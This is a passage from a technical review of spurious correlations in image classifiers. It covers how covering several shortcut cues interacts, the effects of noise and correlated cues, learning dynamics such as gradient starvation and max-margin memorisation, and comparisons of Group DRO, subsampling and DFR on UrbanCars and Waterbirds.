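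The predictor is therefore right on every group once the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered cues. Covering the cues in decreasing order of salience requires covering the fewest. As Alavi acknowledges, Zheng and Makar showed in 2022 that removing a sufficient set of cues is enough; the additive rule determines which sets are sufficient. One of Alavi's simulations has a core of salience 2.94 and five cues of salience 2.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. Covering the two strongest cues leaves a total of 2.0, below the core's 2.94. Starting from the weakest would require covering four.

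Covering the strongest cue first can still cause errors in some groups until other cues are covered too. In another of Alavi's simulations, the core had a reliability of 0.8 and three cues had strengths of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.60. Covering only the 0.95 cue caused the predictor to misclassify images in which the 0.88 cue disagreed with the label. It had classified these images correctly before, because the 0.95 cue had offset the 0.88 cue. Once the 0.88 cue was covered as well, the predictor classified every group correctly. An engineer who checked only those images after the first step might have concluded that the approach was failing.

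The UrbanCars model that Li and colleagues trained on data balanced for the second object fits this account. If the model no longer uses the object, its accuracy should depend only on the background. It scored about 96% when the background agreed with the label and between 30% and 33% when the background disagreed, regardless of which label the object was associated with. The 49-point fall on images where only the background was wrong is probably not due only to losing the object's support, because balancing the object by discarding images also leaves only about a tenth of the data for learning about cars.

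### Tests of the theory

Alavi's paper is a single-author preprint, and it discloses that generative AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments, and interpret the results. This matters little for the additive rule and its consequences, which are short enough to check by hand. The experimental figures deserve more caution until someone else reproduces them.

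Alavi fitted logistic regression to simulated data with three or five cues, with strengths from 0.6 to 0.98. With 100,000 training examples, the rule predicted the wrong outcome for 30 of 7,680 groups, all with margins within 0.10 of zero. With 1,000 examples, it was wrong for 3.8% of groups. Alavi then took 200 random cases with three cues and checked every group after every possible step of covering one more cue. The theory predicted that 813 groups would break, and 98.4% of them did. Those 813 were about 8% of the groups in which the newly covered cue agreed with the label, so most groups had enough margin not to break. The simulated data satisfy the theory's assumptions by construction, so these results mainly show that ordinary sample sizes are large enough for the theory's predictions to hold.

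The cat and dog photographs, which have four cues, are a harder test because a deep network can combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch five times for each of the 16 choices of covered cues, and measured accuracy on all 16 flip groups. In every training image, Alavi redrew the covered cues at random.

An accuracy of about 73% from the animal alone corresponds to a salience of 1.0, compared with 2.94 for each cue. A single uncovered cue should therefore outweigh the animal, and the predictor should get every group right only when all four cues are covered. The average worst-group accuracy was 0.0% under standard training, 0.1% with one cue covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. Among the partial covers, only the one that left just the colour tint uncovered did noticeably better than zero, at 22.1%.

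The weights agree closely with the theory in some cases. Swapping a cue moves the log-odds by twice its salience, so half of the measured movement can be compared with the predicted 2.94. When only one cue was left uncovered, this figure was 3.0 for the corner patch, 2.9 for the border and 3.0 for the grating, but only 1.6 for the tint. With the patch left uncovered, the network scored 95.0% in distribution and averaged 50.0% over the flip groups, the same scores it would get by following the patch and ignoring the animal. Under standard training, however, the patch and the border each had about twice the salience of the tint and the grating, although all four cues had the same strength, so reliability alone doesn't determine how much a network uses a cue.

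The Whac-A-Mole effect, a drop in a group's accuracy when one more cue is covered, should appear when the newly covered cue agrees with the label and some uncovered cue disagrees. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average across the 148 such combinations of covered cues, newly covered cue and group. Of all 512 combinations, 371 showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and 97.6% of these changes went in the predicted direction. Worst-group accuracy rose, held steady or fell by at most half a point in 30 of the 32 possible steps of covering one more cue. In the other two, it fell by less than one point in models whose worst-group accuracy was already about 1%.

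One failed prediction was that covering an agreeing cue makes no difference once every wrong cue in the group is covered. Accuracy in these groups instead fell by 8.5 points on average, and most of the loss came when Alavi covered the last remaining cue. The prediction assumes that the core feature always points to the correct label, but in blurry 32-pixel images of cats it often doesn't. Agreeing cues correct the core feature's mistakes until the last of these cues is covered. In the worked example, covering the strong cue likewise lowers accuracy from 100% to 90% on images where both cues agree with the label. When the core feature is noisy, covering cues therefore lowers accuracy more on familiar data, but the argument about the worst group still holds.

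Alavi added four more marks to the same images, for eight in total. The new ones were another corner patch, a central dot, a stripe and a small checkerboard, and each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Training a network to ignore the original four marks evidently did not teach it to ignore marks in general. Covering only those four barely changed accuracy in distribution, which went from 99.9% to 99.2%. But in the 15 groups where some of the new marks disagree with the label and all the old ones agree, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven of these groups got significantly worse and none improved. The other four had a single wrong mark, which the three remaining new marks outweighed.

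The experiment also exposes a weakness in the prediction-change rate. Randomising any one of the eight marks changed at most 1.3% of the standard network's predictions, because the other seven almost always outweighed it. No mark seems important by that measure, but the network got every image wrong when all eight disagreed with the label. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of the change in the prediction avoids the problem.

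Waterbirds-2S is Alavi's version of the Waterbirds test with a second cue. The background agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the presence or absence of a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark agrees with it 90% of the time. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so it could recognise the birds well. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Cues covered | Neither cue disagrees | Only background disagrees | Only watermark disagrees | Both disagree |
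|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Covering the background lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark is wrong, and covering the watermark lowers it by 5.7 points where only the background is wrong. These effects are much smaller than with the cats and dogs because the bird itself influences the decision more, which is also why covering just one cue helps the worst group a great deal. Of the 16 changes between neighbouring covers, 12 were at least one point and had a consistent sign, and all 12 went in the predicted direction. Alavi repeated the experiment with CLIP's image network, both fine-tuned and with only a new final layer, and all 32 average changes had the predicted sign.

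The rule predicted the size of the changes less well. In the average saliences that Alavi measured, the bird has 4.7 and the two cues together have 3.5, so the bird should determine the prediction in every group. Yet a third of the images in the worst group were misclassified. In these images the bird is unusually hard to recognise or the cues are unusually effective, which the averages don't capture. On realistic data, the rule is a good guide to which groups will gain or lose from covering a cue, but not to how much.

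The background's raw salience, the full change in log-odds when the background is swapped, also rose from 4.4 to 5.0 after Alavi covered the watermark. The effect of swapping the bird rose too, from 9.3 to 11.2, so the background's influence relative to the bird's did not increase. Loss of support therefore seems a better explanation here than amplified reliance.

### Cues that tend to fail together

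Alavi's theorems assume that cues fail independently. When two cues tend to be wrong on the same images, they share some information, and adding their saliences counts it twice. The following table shows the correct log-odds for two cues of strength 0.95, using the joint frequencies given earlier for correlated failures.

| Correlation between the cues' failures | Log-odds when both point to the same label | Weight of each cue | Weight of one cue after covering the other |
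|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.89 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 1.78 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 1.47 if shared equally | 2.94 |

In the middle row, covering one cue raises the weight of the other from 1.78 to 2.94. This is amplified reliance, in addition to the loss of support, and it happens because the remaining cue now supplies information that the two cues shared before.

Covering one cue also helps the worst group less when the cues are correlated. If the cues fail independently, the worst margin improves by 2.94. With a correlation of 0.5 it improves by 0.62, and with a correlation of 1 it does not improve at all. A hospital that covers the metal token in its X-rays may gain little if the grain of the image still identifies the same machine.

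Randomizing a cue still can't lower the worst margin of the best possible predictor. The odds in favour of the correct label become a weighted average of the odds with the cue in each of its two states, so they can't be lower than the smaller of the two. However, a trained network only approximates that predictor, and Alavi's image experiments all used cues that were independent given the label. How well the theorems describe networks trained on correlated cues is an open question.

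### Covering a cue in only part of the data

Engineers often mix edited images with the originals, which leaves the cue partly informative. If they randomise a cue of strength 0.95 in half of the images, it still agrees with the label in 72.5% of them, and its salience falls to 0.97, a third of its original value. In the worked example, the partly randomised strong cue and the weak cue add up to 2.36, slightly more than the core's 2.20, so the predictor still misclassifies the group in which both cues are wrong. The engineers would have to randomise the strong cue in more than 57% of the images for the predictor to classify every group correctly.

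In Alavi's simulations with half of the data edited, only 35% of the predicted breakages occurred, because the covered cues still provided some support. Replacing each covered cue's salience with its reduced value lowered the rule's error rate from 12.2% to 4.0%. The remaining error arose because the covered cues are all informative in the same unedited images and are therefore correlated.

On the cats and dogs, with edits covering all four cues, worst-group accuracy was 40.3% when half the images were edited and 70.9% when all were. In-distribution accuracy was higher with half the images edited, at 85.7% compared with 73.0%. Each cue kept only a little weight, but together the four were enough to compete with a weak core feature. On Waterbirds-2S the difference was negligible (98.0% against 98.2%), presumably because the birds were much easier to recognise.

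### More than two classes

With two labels, all wrong cues point to the same wrong answer, so the core feature has to outweigh their combined salience. With many labels, a wrong background may point to one class and a wrong watermark to another. The core feature then only has to outweigh each cue separately, so adding a second cue should do less harm.

This may help explain a result that seems to conflict with the additive rule. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, trained classifiers on five versions of ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes. The versions showed objects alone, with a background, with a watermark, with both, and with a background and two watermarks. The watermarks varied in font, size and position. The test images had backgrounds from random classes, watermarks from other classes, or both.

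Training on objects alone gave the best results overall, and training with backgrounds gave the worst. Models trained with watermarks did fairly well, so Zhao and colleagues call the background a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one. Training with both cues gave accuracy between that for the background alone and the watermark alone, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this often happens when several cues are present.

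If a model gave each cue a fixed weight, adding a watermark could not make it more accurate on images where both cues are wrong. Wrong cues that point to different classes would explain why accuracy did not fall much below the background-only result, but not why it was higher. The model must have given the background less weight once the watermark was available, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret the result. Two cues with overlapping information would have this effect, as in the table of correlated failures.

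The pattern does not always hold. In the two-class worked example, a predictor trained with the core feature and the strong cue scores 50% on balanced data, one trained with the core feature and the weak cue scores 90%, and one that uses all three features scores 70%. On images where both cues are wrong, the three-feature predictor does no better than the worse of the other two. The coloured digits of Sarridis and colleagues suggest that a second cue can greatly reduce accuracy even with ten classes, although the digit's colour alone might have reduced it just as much.

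## Which cues training picks up, and what noise changes

In Alavi's network, some cues had about twice the salience of others that agreed with the label equally often. A network's reliance on a cue also depends on how easily it learns that cue. Hermann and colleagues (2024) call this ease "availability" and distinguish it from how well a feature predicts the label. A cue that is much more available than the core feature can dominate even if it is less reliable.

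### Reliable features that networks fail to learn

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, tested an extreme case by training small networks on a parity task. The input encodes several independent signs, each plus or minus, and the label is their product. Someone who knew all the signs but one could only guess the label, so the task offers no simpler pattern to learn first. They compared three optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes: gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Muon. With eight signs, all three scored at least 97.5% on new examples. With eleven, they scored between 52% and 63%, although the inputs were clear enough for a predictor that knew the rule to score 99.7%. With thirteen or more, none did noticeably better than guessing.

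The parity task has no spurious cue. If the eleven-sign version had an easily learned one that agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network would very probably use it, because it can barely learn the core feature. An easily learned predictor can dominate a more reliable one, a general pattern that Shah and colleagues described in 2020 as simplicity bias.

A cue's availability depends on the network as well as the image. Li and colleagues ran their watermark test on several networks trained on the same photographs. CutMix, in the second row, is a training technique that pastes pieces of one image into another. The ViT models are transformers, a different architecture from ResNet.

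| Network | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | −14.8 | +22 |
| ViT-B/32 | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | −6.2 | +34 |

The correlation between watermarks and cartons was the same for all four, but its effect on overall accuracy varied by a factor of four. The transformers learned the association, since the watermark still helped them a great deal with cartons, but the watermark overrode the evidence of other objects less often.

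Pretraining also affects which cues a network relies on. When Joshi and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in the standard way, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% for a network pretrained on ImageNet and 12.8% for one that started from random weights. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) found a similar difference with photographs of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour matched the label 95% of the time. A network trained from scratch relied more on the colour, and one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied more on the animal.

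On UrbanCars, a wrong background lowers the standard model's accuracy more than a wrong object does, although the two cues are equally strong. The background fills most of the picture, which probably makes it easier to learn.

### How an easy cue slows down the core feature

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. An image's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so an image has almost no further influence once the model classifies it correctly and with confidence. In 2021 Pezeshki and colleagues called the result gradient starvation, in which learning one predictive feature can inhibit the learning of another.

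The effect grows quickly with the number of cues. Suppose the core feature is always right but the network hasn't started to use it, and the network already gives several independent cues of strength 0.95 their correct saliences. The average pull towards using the core feature then equals the average probability the network assigns to the wrong label.

| Cues already learned | Average pull towards the core | Share of the initial pull |
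|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.095 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.053 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 1.5% |

The pull toward the core feature never reaches zero, so the network would still learn that feature with unlimited time and data. With four cues, however, it would initially learn the feature about 65 times more slowly than with no cues.

In one of Zhang and Liu's tasks, the label is the majority of 17 independent signs, and a single, more prominent cue agrees with the label about 90% of the time in training and 50% in testing. Networks trained on all the inputs scored between 62% and 67%. They were right on 96% to 99% of test examples where the cue agreed with the label, but on only 25% to 38% where it disagreed. Networks trained without the cue scored about 80%, so the 17 signs were learnable.

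This is good evidence of competition but not of starvation in particular. The cue was right more often in training than the networks that used only the signs, so even the best possible predictor would have relied on it heavily. The experiment also can't show whether the networks failed to learn the signs or learned them and gave them too little weight.

### Memorising the exceptions

A network with enough weights can fit every training image, including those in which the cues are wrong. It may learn the core feature to do this, or it may memorise details unique to individual images. Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that the usual training procedure favours memorising because of its max-margin bias. When a linear classifier can fit all the data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss moves towards the solution that has the largest minimum margin among weights of a given total size.

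A small example shows why that solution can be bad. Each of 100 training images has three kinds of feature: a core feature of strength 1 that is always right, a cue of strength 2 that is wrong in a few images, and a private detail of strength 10 that no other image shares. The max-margin classifier then has the following weights.

| Training images with a wrong cue | Weight of the core | Weight of the cue | Margin on a new image with a wrong cue |
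|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.14 | +0.14 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |

In every row, the classifier labels all 100 training images correctly. With five exceptions, it relies mostly on details unique to each image, and it misclassifies every new image in which the cue is wrong. A classifier that used only the core feature would make no mistakes on the training images or the new ones. But with weights of the same total size, its smallest margin would be about half as large, so training moves away from it.

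A network can memorise exceptions more easily when they are rare, so groups in which several cues fail together are particularly likely to be memorised. In a set of 8,000 images with two independent cues of strength 0.95, both cues are wrong in about 20. A random yes-or-no feature has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the labels of all 20, but a large network computes a great many features. The chance of matching the labels of all 380 images in which only the first cue is wrong is practically zero.

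### Shortcuts as the patterns a network learns fastest

Lim and colleagues offer an explanation based on the speed of learning. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one image moves the network's output on another. In a very wide network the kernel stays nearly constant during training, and the output splits into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently of one another. With squared-error loss, the error that remains along a pattern after time t is

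remaining error = initial error × e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

They derived the eigenvalues for a linear network trained on data that form clusters. If the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and the data scatter around each centre with variance σ², then the pattern for a cluster that holds a share π of the data has

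eigenvalue = σ² + π

weight after training = π ÷ (σ² + π), with a sign that depends on the label

Suppose each class has a large cluster with 45% of all the data, where the cue agrees with the label, and a small cluster with 5%, where it disagrees. If the variance within clusters, σ², is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 for the large clusters and 0.15 for the small ones, so the network learns the large clusters 3.7 times as fast. The final weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so longer training does not remove the imbalance. If σ² is only 0.001, the final weights are almost equal. The lasting preference for the large clusters therefore comes from variance within clusters combined with unequal cluster sizes.

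Max-margin bias can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. One known remedy penalizes the size of the network's outputs, which keeps training from enlarging the margins. But Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty grows, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one that squared-error training produces, and that boundary still favours the large clusters.

To apply the theory to real networks, Lim and colleagues measured the availability of a set of labels by how closely it aligns with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. On digits with a small patch in the corner, enlarging the patch from one pixel to seven by seven made the patch labels more available, as expected. The evidence from photographs is weaker. Lim and colleagues chose the "shortcut labels" by hand after looking at the network's test predictions, so some match was expected, but the predictions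 matched the shortcut labels only slightly better than the true ones, by about 83% to 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% to 95.1% on CelebA. With cross-entropy training on Waterbirds, the difference in availability was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.045 across five runs.

Lim and colleagues report that availability also fails as a measure when there are two shortcuts. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. The network first classified every image as a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training images, and later picked up the background, which is right for 95%. Its final test predictions followed the background more closely than the bird, yet the background labels had been less available than the true labels throughout training. The first shortcut raised the true labels' score because they resemble "always landbird" more than the background labels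 do. Using availability to search for cues would therefore have missed the background, which did the most damage.

### What the network learns first, and what longer training does

With the shrunken birds, the network learned the less reliable shortcut first but ended up relying more on the more reliable one. The order is usually simpler with a single strong cue. Joshi and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and colleagues that, when the spurious correlation is strong, the cue mainly determines a network's outputs early in training. Several methods use this to guess which training images are exceptions to the correlation. On coloured digits, Lim and colleagues' network followed the colour more closely than the digit only early in training. It later learned much of the digit's shape, but finished at about 92% accuracy, compared with over 98% for training on uncoloured digits.

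Whether further training helps depends on how close the correlation is to perfect. In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) trained networks to predict the sound of an event from a video. The object's appearance is a cue, because it matches the event in training but has no effect on the sound. Most of their tests use artificial data with eight events and eight appearances. The table gives the squared error on test data in which the appearance is independent of the event. Each column heading is the probability with which they set the appearance to match the event in training. In the remaining cases they picked the appearance at random, which still produced a match one time in eight.

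| Training steps | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

At a correlation of 0.99, training fifteen times as long reduced the error by a factor of 35, but at 1.00 it made the error worse. With a perfect correlation, a predictor that uses only the appearance has exactly the same training loss as one that uses only the event, so the network can't reduce its loss by switching from one to the other, however long it trains. When Xu and colleagues made the network 400 times bigger, the error still stayed between about 0.17 and 0.18.

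The improvement below 1.00 may be smaller on ordinary datasets. Xu and colleagues seem to have generated new examples at every step. If so, a network at 0.99 saw about 900 different exceptions in 400 steps and 13,000 in 6,000 steps, and could not memorise them. A network trained on a fixed dataset sees the same few exceptions repeatedly, and may fit them using details unique to each example instead of learning the core feature.

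A correlation can also be perfect in one part of the data and absent in the rest. Xu and colleagues made the appearance match the event every time for four of the eight events and chose it at random for the other four. The appearance matched only 56% of the time across the whole dataset, but the test error was 0.049 for the first four events and 0.001 for the others. Measuring only the overall correlation can therefore miss a class for which the training data contain no exceptions.

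### Noise in the core feature

Noise that makes the core feature harder to read lowers its reliability, and therefore its salience in the additive rule. In the worked example, the core feature had a reliability of 0.9, the strong cue 0.95 and the weak cue 0.8. If noise reduces the core feature's reliability to 0.75, its salience falls from 2.20 to 1.10. The weak cue, with a salience of 1.39, then outweighs the core feature, and the strong cue, at 2.94, outweighs the two combined.

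| Predictor | Balanced data, core at 0.9 | Balanced data, core at 0.75 | Training conditions, core at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three features | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| Weak cue covered | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Strong cue covered | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Both cues covered | 90% | 75% | 75% |

Before the core feature became noisier, covering the strong cue was enough to raise the predictor's accuracy on balanced data. With the added noise, the predictor follows the weak cue instead, and its accuracy improves only when both cues are covered. Under training conditions, the noise lowers the full predictor's accuracy by less than two points, from 96.7% to 95%. A blurrier camera could therefore make a model much less robust without any visible drop in its score on an ordinary test set.

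Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the core signal while keeping the cue perfectly correlated with the label. As the signal strength rose from 0.2 to 4, the error on test data with independent appearances fell smoothly from 0.263 to 0.003. The training loss could not favour the core feature at any setting, because the cue was always equally good. Raising the signal strength instead made the core feature easier for the network to learn. A network can therefore rely on a perfectly correlated cue but doesn't have to.

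They found the same with moving digits, where the sound depended on the direction of movement and each direction had its own colour in training. When the digits moved a long way in clean frames, a standard network was right about every direction even after the colours changed. When they moved a short way in noisy frames, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Because the noisy frames also had shorter movement, the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall was due to noise alone.

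### Noise in a cue

Noise that hides a cue has the opposite effect. If the network misreads the strong cue in a random 10% of images, the cue's effective reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.86 and its salience falls from 2.94 to 1.82, below the core feature's 2.20. Covering only the weak cue would then give 90% accuracy on balanced data, up from 50% without the noise. Misreading the strong cue in 6% of images is enough to bring its salience below the core feature's.

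The benefit depends on the noise obscuring the spurious cue more than the core feature. Blurring an image hides a thin border or a faint grating, but it also hides a cat's whiskers, and a large patch of colour will probably survive a blur that obscures most of the cat. If the noise is present in training but not in use, the network keeps the lower weight it learned for the cue, so the cue has less influence than it would have had after training on clean images.

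### Noise in the labels

Randomly flipping 1% of the labels in a finite dataset contaminates the rare groups with mislabeled examples, so label noise is relevant to spurious correlations. The flips do not change the decisions of the best possible predictor, because they pull every probability towards one half without pushing any past it.

If all of an image's cues agree with its true label, flipping the recorded label makes them all disagree with it, so the image looks like a member of the rarest group. The next table counts such images among 8,000, for independent cues of strength 0.95 and 1% flipped labels.

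| Cues | Genuine images in which all cues disagree | Mislabelled images that look the same | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 396 | 76 | 16% |
| 2 | 20 | 72 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 65 | over 99% |

With one cue, most of the group are still real exceptions. With two, nearly four in five of its members are labelling errors, and in these the core feature usually contradicts the recorded label too. Giving the group more weight would then train the model to rely less on the core feature. Joshi and colleagues found, with a single cue on SpuCoMNIST, that training for the worst group is sensitive to even a small fraction of wrong labels. By this arithmetic, the problem should be considerably worse with several cues.

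Labelling errors can also correlate with a cue. If hurried annotators label some birds as waterbirds because there is water behind them, the background agrees with the recorded labels more often than with the true ones. A test set labelled by the same annotators would then count the model's mistakes as correct when they match the annotators' own.

### Irrelevant inputs that match the labels by chance

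Inputs that have nothing to do with the label still correlate with it slightly in any finite sample. For d independent noise inputs of variance σ² and n training examples, Zhang and Liu give the expected total squared correlation (strictly, the squared length of the average of label times noise) as

dσ² ÷ n

Each chance correlation between a noise input and the label is tiny, but their combined effect can be substantial. One of the tasks has 2,724 pure noise inputs and 8,192 training examples. If each noise input were weighted by its chance correlation with the label, the weighted sum would classify about 72% of the training examples correctly, but only 50% of new ones, which is no better than chance. The sum would therefore act as a weak cue during training.

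The same task contains no spurious cue, and only 80 of its inputs carry information about the label, while another 320 encode irrelevant patterns. In the hardest half of the examples, the simpler combinations of signals carry no information about the label, and accuracy was about 50% with all three optimisers. Zhang and Liu then repeated the training with the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs frozen at their random starting values, so the noise still entered the network but the network couldn't adapt to it.

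| Training | Test inputs | Accuracy on the hardest half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | All | 50% |
| Standard | Irrelevant inputs blanked out | 50–51% |
| Weights on irrelevant inputs frozen | All | 68–71% |
| Irrelevant inputs blanked out | Irrelevant inputs blanked out | 73–83% |

Removing the noise after training made no difference, so the damage happened during training, when the network was fitting the noise. Freezing only the weights on the patterns, or only those on the pure noise, didn't help. Zhang and Liu acknowledge that the gain might have another explanation. Freezing cut the number of trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, and having fewer trainable weights might have helped wherever they were. The intervention also requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, and nobody knows that for a photograph.

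### Noise whose level tracks the class

When noise is a cue, it weakens the core feature mostly in the class with more noisy images. Suppose 95% of the images in class A and 5% of those in class B are noisy, and the core feature's reliability is 0.9 in clean images and 0.75 in noisy ones. Noise then adds 2.94 to the log-odds of A, and its absence adds 2.94 to the log-odds of B. The margins below are for exceptions (clean images in A and noisy images in B) where the core feature indicates the correct label.

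| Exception | Core and noise level only | With an agreeing cue of strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image of A | −0.75 | +0.64 |
| Noisy image of B | −1.84 | −0.46 |

The predictor gets both kinds of exception wrong at first. A second cue can correct its predictions on clean images of A but not on noisy images of B, because the misleading noise also hides the evidence that would correct them. An ordinary cue such as a border harms both classes equally. With a noise cue, accuracy averaged over the two classes can mask a much higher error rate in one of them, so it helps to report each class separately.

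Covering a noise cue also does more harm. Adding noise to the clean images until both classes look alike would remove the correlation, but it would lower the core's reliability to 0.75 everywhere. Cues that the core previously outweighed might then take over, as the weak cue did above.

### Experiments that combine noise and cues

SpuCoMNIST lets users vary the noise and the cue together. Joshi and colleagues report that methods that try to infer the groups struggle on it when the cue is subtle. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) also treats spurious correlations and feature noise together. Its method preserves the features that a network learned without labels before supervised training begins.

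Two of Zhang and Liu's tasks contain cues and noise at once. In the first, the label is the product of two signs. One pair of signs determines the label in 60% of examples, a second pair in 30% and a third in 10%. Each example also contains many noise inputs and a cue that agrees with the label about 65% of the time in training. On the rarest kind of example, standard training scored 56% with momentum or Adam and 68% with Muon. Freezing the weights on the pure noise inputs raised all three scores to between 84% and 89%, although the cue remained and the rare kind was no more common. Blanking out all the irrelevant inputs except the cue gave 87% to 90%.

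The network therefore had enough rare examples, about 820, to learn the rule. Chance correlations in the noise interfered with learning more than the cue did. Someone who looked only for a spurious cue to explain the poor accuracy on a rare group would probably have misidentified the cause. Freezing the noise weights also eliminated Muon's 12-point lead over momentum, so the ranking of optimisers on rare groups may depend on how much irrelevant input the data contain.

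The second task has several cues, both kinds of irrelevant input, and a rule as complex as the one in the noise-only task. When Zhang and Liu blanked out everything except the core signals in both training and testing, accuracy on the hardest examples rose only to 51–52%. Those examples made up a quarter of the data instead of half, and their signal was weaker relative to the noise in the core itself. Even with every cue and irrelevant input removed, the networks could not learn the core feature.

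## Methods that use labels for the cues

When every training image is labelled with its background and second object, a training method can compare the groups these labels define and change how much each group counts. Such labels are expensive, and methods differ in how many they need and which images need them. With two cues, both labelled, the best of these methods produce predictors that barely rely on the cues. They do much worse when one of the two cues is unlabelled or when there are four cues.

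### Four methods

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

objective = the largest, over all groups, of (average loss within the group)

Each group has a weight. The weights start out equal, and training repeats two steps for each batch of images:

1. new weight = old weight × e^(η × loss of the group), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1
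2. adjust the model to lower the sum over all groups of (weight × loss of the group)

With η = 0.01, if one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other's grows by about 1% per step and is ten times as large after about 230 steps. The method stops working once the network has memorised the rare images, because their loss is then close to zero and no group has a much higher loss than the others. It therefore needs regularisation or early stopping.

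Group subsampling keeps all the images in the smallest group and randomly selects the same number from each of the other groups. Training then proceeds as usual on the remaining images.

A domain-independent classifier has one shared network and a separate final layer, or head, for each combination of cue values. At test time it adds up the outputs of all the heads. In UrbanCars, the head for urban backgrounds with urban objects trains on 3,610 urban cars and 10 country cars. The cues are the same in all 3,620 images, so they can't help this head tell the cars apart. They only affect its baseline, which is log(3,610/10) = 5.89 in favour of "urban", the same as the combined salience of two cues of strength 0.95. The head for country backgrounds with country objects has a baseline of −5.89, and the two mixed heads have baselines of 0. These baselines cancel in the sum, leaving only the evidence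 from the car.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. DFR trains the whole network in the standard way, discards the final layer, and fits a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. The new layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Fitting it takes minutes, and only the small dataset needs cue labels.

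With one cue, the methods that use cue labels perform similarly. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 89.1% for subsampling, 91.4% for Group DRO and 92.9% for DFR, compared with 74.9% for ERM. On CelebA, Group DRO reached 88.9% and DFR 88.3%, compared with 46.9% for ERM.

### Two cues, both labelled

The methods differ much more on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues gave each of them the labels for both cues.

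| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| DFR | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

As the cancellation argument predicts, the domain-independent classifier is right on about 89% of images in which both cues are wrong, close to the roughly 90% that seems achievable from the car alone. Group DRO reaches 75% on the same images, probably in part because each of the two rarest groups has only 10 training images, which a large network can easily memorise. Subsampling probably leaves too few images for the model to learn much about cars.

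### Two cues, one labelled

In practice, people label the cues they know about. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with labels for only one cue at a time.

| Labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ERM | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
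| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | ERM | 97.6% | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

All eight runs with a mitigation method shrink the gap for the labelled cue and widen the gap for the other cue. The worst case is the object-balanced subsampling described earlier, which widens the background gap from −15.4 to −60.2. DFR widens the other cue's gap the least, but it also shrinks the labelled cue's gap the least.

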